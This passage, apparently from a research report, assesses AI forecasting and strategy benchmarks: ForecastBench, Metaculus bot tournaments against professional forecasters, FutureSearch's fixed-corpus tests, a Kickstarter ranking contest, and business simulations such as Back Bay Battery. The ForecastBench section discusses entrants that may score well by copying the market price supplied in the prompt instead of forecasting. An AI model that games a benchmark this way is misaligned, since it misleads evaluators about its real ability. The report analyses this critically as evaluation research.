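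Good Judgment also criticized the questions. It noted that "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" counts as a market question, although the answer comes from a climate database. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes from an FRI survey in which many superforecasters expected AI to beat the benchmark early but doubted that this would mean much. They thought that weather, sport and finance questions suit machines, and one said that with so many systems entering, a system would eventually beat the benchmark by chance.

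### The price in the prompt

The hardest objection to answer is that entrants may be copying market prices. With each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so an entrant could get a respectable score just by repeating it. FRI reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

Dominus calculated that copying the displayed market price would have earned about 70.9 on the market half of the Brier Index in August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below that. ForecastBench's own simple models, which have no search tools, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, still below the score for copying it exactly.

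In *The Copier Line*, 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for running so many tests. The paper's headline presents this as a comparison with the price the forecasters were shown, which was ten days older and less accurate, so it somewhat overstates how poorly they did. The 527 also include many old and weak models, so the count describes the typical entrant and is little evidence about the best.

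Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median did beat the due-date price on an ordinary test without that correction, by 0.022 (95 percent interval 0.006 to 0.040) and 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035) respectively. Dominus argues that neither needs the correction because other people had singled them out in advance. That is true of the superforecasters, but FRI singled out Cassi's system because it was at the top of the same leaderboard, so some of its lead is probably luck.

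The superforecasters also had the market price, and some of their written explanations refer to it. Since they and the AI started from the same information and improved on it by similar amounts, the copying problem does not refute parity. But it does make the scores a poor guide to how well AI forecasts when there is no market price, which is usually the case for a board's questions, such as whether its dealers in Argentina will stay loyal. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market, and the system's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters did better than both the AI system and the market.

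### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a tournament series, FutureEval, that avoids some of these problems. Metaculus doesn't give the bots a market price, though they may find one online, and the bots compete against people forecasting at the same time.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes the contest held from January to April 2026. In it, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their forecasting records on its platform, answered 99 of the questions. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the questions the Pros were not given, then combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast, usually by taking the median. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had 90 minutes and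 could not see what the Pros had said.

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score in each season. The last column converts that score into the probability the bots would have given the actual outcome if the Pros had given it 60 percent.

| Season | Bots' score against Pros | 95% interval | Bots' forecast where Pros said 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
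| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.0 | 60% |

In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros' lead across 93 questions was far too large to be luck. By spring 2026 it had shrunk to 1.25 points and was no longer statistically significant. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points per question with a p-value of 0.935, which implies the interval in the last row. Either side could be several points better. AI's improvement relative to the Pros since 2025 is beyond reasonable doubt, but the change from spring to summer could easily be noise.

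In July, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date, and quoted its statement that the Pros had won every contest "by a large margin". Metaculus published the spring result about six weeks later.

The Pros have kept more of their lead as individuals than as a team. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Pooling probably helps the bots more because the Pros can read one another's forecasts, so they have already done some pooling before Metaculus takes the median. But the pooled bots have to be good. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros.

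Better models and better harnesses, the software built around the models, account for some of the bots' progress. Metaculus enters simple bots of its own, which search the news, run one standard prompt five times and combine the answers. The best of these came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, behind bots with more elaborate software.

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest with about fifty questions a season. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup, the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won before. A bot named laertes won, according to standings published by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting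 agents. FutureSearch's own bot came second, just ahead of the top human.

Luck plays a large part in a contest of only fifty questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) recorded that laertes was already in first place on 20 August, with people in second and third. The Cup also adds up points across questions, which favours bots because they can forecast without taking breaks. Its result is therefore weaker evidence than the FutureEval comparison, but it supports the same conclusion. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

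### Better research or better judgment?

Metaculus describes forecasting as a test of ["information retrieval, world modeling, judgment under uncertainty"]. An agent could therefore win by finding a document the others missed, without weighing the evidence any better than they did.

FutureSearch built a benchmark that can partly separate the two. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), which has 1,417 questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that year. Agents answer them later, as if it were still October, and can search only a fixed collection of about 15 million documents from before the outcomes. The researchers used models whose training ended before the questions resolved, and excluded Claude Opus 4.7 after finding that it knew some of the answers. Because the collection never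 changes, they could run the same question repeatedly under different conditions.

In one condition, each model did its own research. In another, it received summaries that an earlier system had prepared, and could not search further. These are the Brier scores:

| Model | Own research | Supplied research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
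| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was the best forecaster when it could search, but Gemini was best when all four models had the same evidence, so Opus's advantage seems to have come from research. Research also takes judgment, though, because a model has to decide what to look for. The prompt mattered too. With the supplied research and a longer prompt full of forecasting advice, Gemini scored 0.129, slightly better than Opus on its own.

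FutureSearch's own system, which combines several agents' work, scored 0.119, against 0.130 for Opus on the same questions. Averaging four agent runs gave 0.125, so a good part of the gain came from pooling. Liptay and colleagues also had a language model rank the habits of good forecasters by how prominent they were in each written explanation. Asking "if this forecast turns out wrong, why?" was among the top three in 38 percent of the combined system's explanations and about 10 percent of Opus's. This is suggestive, but the combined system structures its explanations differently, which may account for some of the difference.

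Human experts read 130 of Opus's worst forecasts and judged most of them sound despite the outcome. They found serious reasoning mistakes in 24. Many of these mistakes bear on executive judgment because they were about what leaders had reason to want and whether they would do what they had announced.

In one case, a union of Nigerian university lecturers had begun a two-week warning strike, and its president said the next stage would be "total". Opus estimated a 72 percent chance of a further long strike. It had read that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this out of its final reasoning. FutureSearch's combined system estimated 30 percent, because negotiations had made progress on five of seven demands, the union usually allowed a grace period, and universities would soon close for Christmas. The union suspended the strike and later signed an agreement. A board makes the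 same kind of assessment when a competitor threatens to match any price cut, and it could lose a market by taking the threat literally.

Newer models forecast better, though nobody has published a comparable study of their mistakes. FutureSearch tested models between June and August 2026 on BTF-3, the 2,386-question successor to BTF-2. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.135 at its low-effort setting. The combined system scored 0.116, so its lead over the best single model was less than half its lead on BTF-2. Opus 5's training ran until May 2026, close to the dates of the questions. FutureSearch checked for leaked answers in several ways and found none, but says that fresher background knowledge may have helped. Neither BTF-2 nor BTF-3 includes human forecasters.

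### The questions that tournaments leave out

A tournament question needs an exact definition of what would count as a yes, and its answer must arrive before the organisers want to publish. Even with careful wording, Metaculus had to annul 30 of its 327 spring questions. Many of the questions a board most wants answered would not qualify. For example, "Will leaving Brazil damage our reputation in the region?" has no agreed answer. Someone could replace it with "Will orders from Argentine dealers fall by more than 10 percent by June?", but choosing that substitute is a large part of the judgment, and in a tournament the question writers do it for the contestants.

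The questions in these tournaments also resolve quickly. BTF-2's took at most two and a half months, and a FutureEval season lasts about four. If it takes three years to tell whether the Brazilian exit worked, a model that forecasts the result today will be long obsolete when its forecast is scored. Accuracy over ten weeks may carry over to three years, but the tournaments don't test this. Short time frames favour forecasters who assume that little will change. In FutureEval's spring season, 67 percent of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no", and the standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a reminder that the world changes slowly most of the time.

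Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI's rapid progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. A single miss like this proves little, since events given a 5 percent chance do sometimes happen, but Alexander treats it as part of a pattern. A company's new business model also has few precedents, so forecasters may misjudge it too.

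The most serious omission for an executive is conditional questions, whose answers depend on what the executive does. A board deciding whether to leave Brazil wants to know whether profits will rise if it leaves and whether they will rise if it stays. FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. FRI is working on a new test.

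Conditional questions are hard to score because the board never sees the result of the option it rejected. They can also mislead even when the forecast is accurate. Companies that leave a country are often already in trouble, so "if a manufacturer leaves, its profits will probably fall" may be true even if staying would reduce profits more. The board needs a causal forecast, which estimates the difference that leaving itself would make, and must then turn that forecast into a decision.

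FRI's researchers plan to study the problem with *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. As in a business simulation, they can replay a saved game with one thing changed, which gives them the correct answer to both the conditional and the causal question. Forecasting the real world is harder than forecasting a game, but Alexander hopes the drop in accuracy from ordinary questions to causal ones will be similar in both.

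## Can AI pick winning ventures, and is that the same as strategy?

Most questions in forecasting tournaments have little to do with running a company. A contest to pick winning ventures is more relevant, because the forecaster has to compare several proposals and say which will do best. The appliance manufacturer's board would face the same task if it could spend the money budgeted for Brazil on any of five other projects.

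Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ran a prediction contest using Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to help bring new products to market. They chose 30 American technology projects, each seeking at least $10,000, that launched after every model in the test had finished training. Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money, 19 language models and two groups of people predicted which would raise the most. The researchers publicly archived the predictions before they knew the results. The models and people all worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 wrote from the campaign pages, leaving out names, funding goals and the money raised so far.

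Each model compared the 30 projects two at a time. It saw all 435 possible pairs in both orders, in case it favoured whichever project came first, which made 870 comparisons. In each one, the model wrote a short analysis and named a winner. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by number of wins.

The researchers had 346 managers from the survey site Prolific judge three pairs of projects each, then combined their choices into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects from printed sheets, on camera, so that they couldn't consult an AI.

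### What the rankings showed

Rank correlation measures how closely a predicted order matches the real one. For each project, take the gap d between its predicted and actual places, square it, and add up the squares. With n projects, Spearman's version of the measure is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A perfect order scores 1, a reversed order −1, and random orders average 0. Suppose five projects finish in the order A, B, C, D, E. A forecaster who predicted B, A, C, E, D put four projects one place off, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A second forecaster predicted B, C, D, E, A. This puts six of the ten pairs in the correct order, but the winner is four places off and the other projects are one place off each, so Σd² is 20 and the correlation is 0.

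| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

Four versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71. Other results are harder to explain by general ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, scored only 0.35, while the very small Gemma 3 4B scored 0.55.

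The gap between the best model and the best person is smaller than the publicity suggests. Smelser (2026), in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, put the best human result at three correct pairs in five. The paper's introduction also gives "roughly 60%", but its results section gives 67 percent. The difference in rank correlation between Gemini and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The best model was also chosen from 19, while the best human ranking was chosen from four, so the model's lead may owe more to luck. On a second sample of 26 projects, which only models judged, Gemini's score fell to about 0.65 and a GPT-5 version led with 0.69. Many of those projects raised almost nothing, which made them harder to rank, so the drop may not be entirely due to luck.

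I would be more worried about the missing baseline.

The paper does not compare its forecasters with a simple rule, but its list of projects makes one easy to test. Thirteen of the 30 projects were physical products and 17 were apps, software or websites, and the eight that raised the most were all physical. Ranking every physical product above every digital one, with ties inside each group, gives a correlation of 0.63. Only five of the 19 models did better, and no human ranking did. Such a rule is easy to find once the results are known, but this one also gives a correlation of 0.58 on the second sample. Much of the models' lead may come from knowing that Kickstarter's backers prefer gadgets to apps, which is a useful fact but only about one website.

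Giving everyone the same text made the contest fair, but it meant nobody could question the founders or try a prototype, as investors normally would. The three investors were business students or recent graduates, though they had experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting. The managers took a 15-minute survey for $7.50 and a small chance of a bonus. Unlike Metaculus's Pros, none of these participants were selected for their track records. Pledges are also an imperfect measure of success, since a project can raise half a million dollars and then fail to deliver.

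Investors care most about the few biggest winners, and by that measure the managers beat all three investors. The last column of the table shows the money raised by a forecaster's top five projects as a share of the money raised by the real top five. Two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78 percent of the real top five's total, so the score depends mostly on whether a forecaster picked both. Forecasters who put both in their top five scored at least 78 percent, while those who missed either could not score much above two-thirds.

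### Why pooling did not beat the best model

Averaging forecasts helps when the forecasters are about equally good and make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel. Gemini was far better than the best investor, so the average of their forecasts scored 0.67, which is far better than the investor alone but worse than Gemini alone.

The leading models were closer in ability but made similar mistakes. Rankings by the four stronger GPT-5 versions correlated with one another at 0.80 or more. If n forecasts have errors that correlate at r, they hold about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.9 hold about as much as 1.1 independent ones. Running four models ten times each and pooling the runs barely changed the average score. Averaging Gemini with GPT-5 mini gave 0.77, but the improvement could easily be due to chance.

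Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person who reviews a better machine's forecasts makes them worse. Their figures suggest that this depends on which person is paired with which model. Averaging the best investor (0.45) with the weak model GPT-5 nano (0.43) gave a score of 0.56, well above either alone, although with 30 projects this too could be chance. Nobody could have known in advance which model would be best, and a company that had chosen Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have benefited from a second opinion. The investors also never worked with a model, because the researchers only averaged finished rankings. Trials of managers using AI test such collaboration more directly.

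### Start-ups, mergers and acquisitions

Other studies use outcomes that matter more than pledges. In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 9,000 anonymised founder profiles to test how well models predict which founders succeeded. They estimate that 1.9 percent of start-ups backed indiscriminately succeed, compared with about 5.5 percent of those backed by leading venture firms, or 2.9 times the rate.

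*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that 59 percent of the founders GPT-5 picked on this benchmark were successes. GPT-5's F0.5 score, which combines this precision (P) with recall (R, the share of all successes that it found), was only 16.2 percent. Since F0.5 = 1.25PR/(0.25P + R), its recall must have been about 4 percent, so it missed about 96 percent of the successful founders. Precision also rises with the share of successes in the sample, so the 59 percent is comparable with the venture firms' 5.5 percent only if successes are equally rare in both. The profiles describe past careers, so a model may have recognised a famous founder, although anonymising the profiles cut the risk of identification by more than 90 percent.

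The evidence on mergers is stronger but covers a narrower question. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) tests AI predictions of whether announced takeovers will go through. Twelve AI agents research each deal, and a language model trained on post-mortems of earlier deals turns their findings into probabilities. The test covered 404 large deals announced between February and December 2025, after the models' training data ended. About 84 percent of deals close, so the researchers used a version of the Brier score that gives good and bad outcomes equal total weight (lower is still better).

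The system scored 0.151, against 0.199 for probabilities derived from share prices and 0.186 for a conventional statistical model. General-purpose language models given the same research scored between 0.201 and 0.259, no better than the market, so the specialised training accounts for much of the system's advantage. The system's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.36 with the market's, so it is unlikely to have been copying prices, as entrants on ForecastBench may have done.

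Whether a takeover closes is a poor measure of whether it was a good idea. In *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making*, Qu, Kumar and Tong (2026) use a somewhat better one, the reaction of the buyer's share price to the announcement. They trained machine-learning models (not language models) to predict this reaction, using 10,590 American acquisitions, and tested them on 2,647 later ones, from 2012 to 2022. Buyers could have captured more value by skipping the deals for which the models predicted a fall. Managers' choices were still better than chance, since the models predicted better reactions to their actual deals than to random pairings of companies. But the share price on announcement reflects investors' first guess about how an acquisition will turn out, and that guess can be wrong.

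### From a forecast to a decision

NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?*, a summary of the Kickstarter study from Peterson's own business school, uses forecasts of ventures to suggest that "AI decision-making" may already surpass human judgment. The gap between forecasting how ventures will do and making strategic decisions is larger than it looks.

Suppose a company can afford one of two ventures, each costing 1 million. The first has a 30 percent chance of returning 5 million, the second has a 60 percent chance of returning 2 million, and either returns nothing if it fails. The first has an expected profit of 0.3 × 5 million − 1 million = 500,000, and the second has an expected profit of 0.6 × 2 million − 1 million = 200,000. A forecaster who reliably picks the venture more likely to succeed will choose the second, despite its lower expected profit. That might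 still be the right choice for a company that would go bankrupt if it lost 1 million. The decision depends on the payoffs and how large a loss the company can bear, as well as the probability of success.

Price matters as well. Say a buyer has offered $50 a share for a company whose shares trade at $48 and would drop to $30 if the deal collapsed. Buying at $48 pays off on average only if the deal's chance of closing is above (48 − 30)/(50 − 30), or 90 percent. An investor who correctly puts the chance at 80 percent should not buy, even though the deal will probably close.

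Forecasting contests also give entrants the options, as with the 30 Kickstarter projects. The appliance company's board, however, may do best with a plan nobody has listed, such as licensing its designs to a Brazilian firm. Some evidence suggests that AI can propose options. In an earlier study that Csaszar cites, experienced investors rated a language model's business plans higher, on average, than those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. But those ratings are opinions, and nobody carried out the plans to see which made money.

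Forecasting how much a Kickstarter project will raise does not affect the amount, but an executive's choice and the way the company carries it out both affect the outcome. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde point out that the result of an acquisition depends partly on whether the buyer can combine two cultures and realise the savings it planned. To predict that result, a model would have to judge the company it is advising as well as the market.

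Finally, the board may be asking the wrong question. If the Brazilian business loses money mainly because head office charges it too much for parts, the loss is partly bookkeeping, and leaving could destroy a profitable operation. An accurate forecast of profits after an exit would not reveal this unless somebody thought to ask. Mari Sako, a management scholar at Oxford, makes this argument in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a debate published in *Strategy Science*. She writes that professional judgment includes formulating the problem, whereas "exams give you the problems".

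### Felin against Csaszar

The same debate includes a disagreement about whether predicting well could ever amount to strategy. Teppo Felin of the University of Utah, building on work with Matthias Holweg, argues that AI cannot do strategy. In their view, a strategist starts with a theory of what would create value, often one that most people reject, and then acts to make it true. A language model learns which patterns were common in past text, so its output tends to reflect what most people already believed. Felin and Holweg imagine a model trained in 1633 on all the scientific writing of the time. Its answer to a question about Galileo would be that his sun-centred theory was wrong.

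Felin says that real models now provide evidence for this. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained "time-locked" models on text from before cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946, and he reports that they summarise the beliefs of their day without theorising beyond them. But he gives no scores, and these models are tiny by current standards, so their failure is weak evidence about the best models. Most of Galileo's learned contemporaries would have failed the test too. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI in November 2026, also counts against the strongest form of the claim, that models trained on the past can't produce anything new.

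His evidence from venture capital is better. A 2025 study by Bonelli found that investors who adopted machine learning and similar tools moved towards start-ups resembling past successes. They became better at predicting familiar kinds of outcome but less likely to back the unusual companies that became rare, major successes. Another study, by Gius, found that disagreement among the judges of start-up competitions predicted which start-ups would succeed. If so, averaging the judges' opinions discards useful information. But a model could learn to use that disagreement, so this is an argument against averaging more than against AI.

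Csaszar's answer to whether AI can do strategy is "Yes—If We Make Strategy Verifiable". He defines strategy as choosing present actions that create superior future value, which makes foresight central. Chess programs improved because every game ends in a clear result, and he thinks strategy has lacked an equivalent. He wants contests with real outcomes, expert comparisons of plans by people and machines, and tests of qualities such as causal reasoning and appetite for risk. He imagines a system that would generate very many options, have some agents attack them and others simulate rivals and customers, and keep the best, rather than a chatbot that tells a chief executive what to do next. He responds to the objection that AI learns only from the past by saying that people do too.

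Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, points out a problem with this plan. Past results can show a model what a good decision looks like for routine choices such as marketing campaigns, but it is unclear what the correct answers in the training data would be for large decisions where innovation matters most. The mathematical result doesn't solve this problem, because a proof can be checked as soon as it is written, whereas no one can immediately check whether leaving a market was the right decision.

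The Kickstarter tournament can't settle the dispute, since both sides could have predicted its result. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde allow that standardised summaries and quick consumer reactions may suit pattern-matching. A better test would concentrate on unusual ventures. Before any results came in, the organisers would record how closely each venture resembled earlier ones and how much experienced investors disagreed about it. If Felin is right, the models' advantage should shrink or reverse among the unfamiliar and disputed ventures, whereas if Csaszar is right, it should survive, at least after the models have had feedback from earlier rounds. The contest would have to be large, because at a success rate of 1.9 percent, 1,000 start-ups would include only about 19 successes.

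Researchers could get an answer sooner by training a larger time-locked model on text up to 1995, having it rank the start-ups of the following decade, and comparing its choices with those of investors at the time. This would still test only how well AI chooses between other people's theories. Testing whether it can form its own would require people and models to propose ventures for the same market, and an investor to fund a random selection from each group without knowing who had proposed what.

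Even then, the two sides would need to agree beforehand on what counts as strategy. Otherwise, Felin could reclassify any success as mere prediction, and Csaszar could make strategy verifiable by reducing it to the parts that are easy to score, such as ranking 30 summaries of projects that other people invented.

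## How do models do in business-school strategy exercises?

In a business-school strategy exercise, the player runs an imaginary company, setting prices and spending a budget. Each round starts from wherever the last round's decisions left the company, whereas the Kickstarter contest required a single ranking that didn't affect any later decision. Students can learn in an afternoon how bad decisions ruin a business. The exercises also suit AI testing because many use outcome grading, with scores based on profits and sales.

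### A simulated car company

An early and much-quoted experiment ran from February to July 2024. Its 344 participants were students at Central and South Asian universities and senior executives at a South Asian bank. Each ran a company in a simplified model of the American car market, choosing each year from more than 500,000 possible combinations of decisions. They tried to raise the company's market value and avoid being fired by a simulated board for as long as possible. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, then played the same game. *New research* (2024), an announcement by Cambridge Judge Business School, which hosted the experiment, reports that AI did better than people on profitability and market share but struggled with unpredictable shocks.

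The researchers compared GPT-4o with only four of the participants, the two best students and two executives, according to their *Harvard Business Review* article, which The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024) reproduces. GPT-4o beat the top players on nearly every measure. But after a string of successes it kept pushing for growth and profit until the simulated Covid-19 pandemic upset the market, and the board dismissed it sooner than the students. The students had avoided rigid contracts, kept inventories low and grown cautiously. The executives made the same mistake as GPT-4o, and the board also dismissed them sooner than the students.

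The article calls the early dismissal a critical flaw, but four players are too few to show either a flaw or an advantage. Luck probably helped the two best students survive, so GPT-4o might have outlasted a typical student. The executives knew banking rather than the car industry. Hamza Mudassir, who co-wrote the article, also founded the start-up that built the game and is developing similar simulations for companies and governments.

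### Eight years at a battery maker

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 34 models, hundreds of games and 249 MBA students for comparison. The test used Back Bay Battery, an exercise Clayton Christensen and Willy Shih designed for Harvard Business School Publishing. The player manages a fictional battery company for eight simulated years. At the start, about 80 percent of the company's revenue comes from an established type of battery and the rest from supercapacitors, a newer way of storing energy that so far suits few customers.

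Each year has four steps:

1. The manager reads reports on sales, profits, customers' preferences and market news.
2. For each technology, she sets a price and forecasts the year's sales.
3. She divides a research budget among five kinds of improvement to each technology, such as faster recharging or cheaper production.
4. The program calculates the results, which become the starting point for the next year.

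The research budget can't exceed 3 percent of forecast revenue, so an optimistic forecast allows more spending on research. But it also puts the manager's job at risk. She is fired if sales fall short of the forecast by half in any year, or by more than 20 percent in more than three years, or if the business loses money three years in a row.

Around the fourth year, foreign competitors push prices down and sales of the old batteries drop, whatever the manager does. Supercapacitors need several years of steady research before they meet customers' needs, but then their sales can grow very fast. A manager who ignores them can make good profits for eight years and still end with a weaker company than she started with. But if a manager switches too early, the old business won't earn enough to fund the research. The best results usually come from making the old batteries more cheaply while investing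 modestly in supercapacitors from the beginning.

Many models' training data includes material about this exercise. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials. The researchers therefore rewrote the briefing for the test and changed the names, calling the company "EnergyCo" and supercapacitors "Quantum Storage Cells". None of the six models could say anything useful about a simulation called EnergyCo. A model might still recognise the scenario while playing, but recall would presumably help newer models at least as much as older ones, so it can't easily explain why some newer models did worse.

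The game has no official score, and players are not told whether profit, revenue or growth matters most. Allen and McDonald combined three results: cumulative profit (P), cumulative revenue (R) and final-year revenue from supercapacitors (E). They left E out of R to reduce double counting. Then they placed each result on a scale from the worst run in the data to the best, and averaged the three:

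score = ⅓ × [(P − Pmin)/(Pmax − Pmin) + (R − Rmin)/(Rmax − Rmin) + (E − Emin)/(Emax − Emin)]

A run that was best on all three measures would score 1. The scale depends on which runs are in the data, so a model's rank is more informative than its exact score.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than the average student. By early 2025, several models did better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But in August 2025, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 all scored below the student average, and in December so did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3. GPT-5 and similar models made good profits from the old batteries but earned little from supercapacitors, and they tended to lose their jobs earlier. In one explanation, GPT-5 wrote "Pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times", where QSC is the disguised name for supercapacitors.

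The student average is a modest benchmark. Students made an average cumulative profit of $62 million, but Allen and McDonald's standard error implies a standard deviation of about $80 million, so results varied widely. However, the students were taking a course on this kind of problem and had one or two hours to play. The study doesn't compare these results with a fixed rule, such as putting a third of the research budget into supercapacitors every year, which would show how much judgment the game requires.

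### Did newer models become worse strategists?

Allen and McDonald compared the scores with results on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Up to o4-mini, models that were better at science also tended to be better managers, but among the latest models tested, those better at science tended to be worse managers. They suggest that developers may be improving models for science, coding and chat in ways that weaken forward-looking strategic reasoning. The study's public page, *BBB Benchmark*, also describes a "recent regression by the latest state-of-the-art models". The newest models in the paper are now a year behind the leading ones, so the regression may not have lasted.

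Whether a model is lighter or heavier seems to matter as much as whether it is old or new. The versions of o3 and o4-mini in the study are both dated 16 April 2025, yet o4-mini came second and o3 did worse than the students. Claude Sonnet 4, which is a month newer than both, did well.

The composite also gives growth more weight than its division into equal thirds implies. Across the models' runs, cumulative revenue and final supercapacitor revenue correlated at 0.76, so two of the three parts largely measure the same thing. Suppose one manager scores 1.0 on profit and 0.2 on each of the other measures, while a second scores 0.5 on profit and 0.6 on each of the others. The second manager has the higher composite score, 0.57 to 0.47. If profit made up half the composite and the other measures a quarter each, the first would lead by 0.60 to 0.55. Profit alone would be a worse measure, because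 it leaves out the company's value at the end of the game. A better measure would add an estimate of that value to the profits already earned, but the result would depend on how heavily future profits were discounted.

Two further versions of the exercise make the results harder to interpret. In one, the manager couldn't lose her job. In the other, she could, but the model had instructions to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable.

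| Version | Lighter models of late 2024 and early 2025 | Stronger models of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal possible, no goal given | o3-mini first, several above the student average | GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro below the student average |
| Dismissal impossible, no goal given | Mostly still ahead, but o3-mini much weaker | GPT-5.2 first; GPT-5 and o3 still high on profit and low on supercapacitors |
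| Dismissal possible, told to grow the new technology | o3-mini and similar models overspent on it and lost their jobs early | GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly better than without the instruction |

The second row weakens the idea that o3-mini was the best strategist. It had succeeded more because its cautious pricing kept it from being fired than because it invested in supercapacitors. When models could no longer be fired, o3-mini ranked lower, and GPT-5.2, one of the newest models in the study, came first.

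When given the goal in the third row, newer models generally did better than older ones, so the reversal disappeared. That fits the explanation that GPT-5 and its contemporaries assumed their job was to protect profits when they were given no goal. However, average scores were lower with the instruction than without it, and the stronger models that received it still scored below the lighter models that didn't. Neither set of instructions told the models how Allen and McDonald would score them. The students didn't know either, but their course on disruptive technologies gave them a strong hint. A fairer test would tell everyone the three measures and their weights.

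Back Bay Battery also rewards patient investment in the new technology, because that is the lesson it was designed to teach, and the program contains no chance events. In real companies, some new technologies never become good enough, and a manager who pauses research on them saves money. Csaszar and colleagues make a related objection in their Kickstarter study, that simulations test performance against "known payoff structures" rather than foresight about uncertain outcomes. To distinguish good judgment from a liking for new technology, researchers would need many versions of the game, including some in which the supercapacitors fail. Each version would have to give enough early evidence for a careful player to tell which one she was in. Allen and McDonald themselves call for families of scenarios.

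Several of the strongest models of 2025 favoured the existing business when nobody gave them a goal, which hurt their performance in this particular game. Their results therefore aren't enough to show a decline in strategic ability.

### A habit of staying with what works

Experiments outside business suggest that the tendency extends beyond batteries. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and must try each one to learn its value. The models turned small, accidental differences into lasting preferences and explored too little when uncertainty was high and exploring would have taught them the most.

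*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examined models that chose one experiment after another. Models that reasoned before answering mentioned exploration in 92 percent of their written reasoning. But how strongly they stated an intention to explore did not correlate with how novel or rare their next choices were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. Reasoning also strengthened the bias against exploring. An executive who reads a model's plan should therefore check whether it funds the innovation it describes.

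The two studies give different explanations for the cause. The models barely responded to new evidence in the bandit problems but overreacted to it in the biochemical tasks. Reasoning can't fully explain the Back Bay Battery results either, since o3-mini and o4-mini are also reasoning models. Not all newer models share the habit. In a 500-day start-up simulation, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept trying new strategies while Claude Opus 4.7 mostly cut costs, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*.

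Such a bias could lead a model to recommend that the appliance manufacturer leave Brazil too soon if the board regards it as a young market that needs years of investment. The same model might recommend staying too long if Brazil is an old and familiar part of the company.

### Writing about strategy

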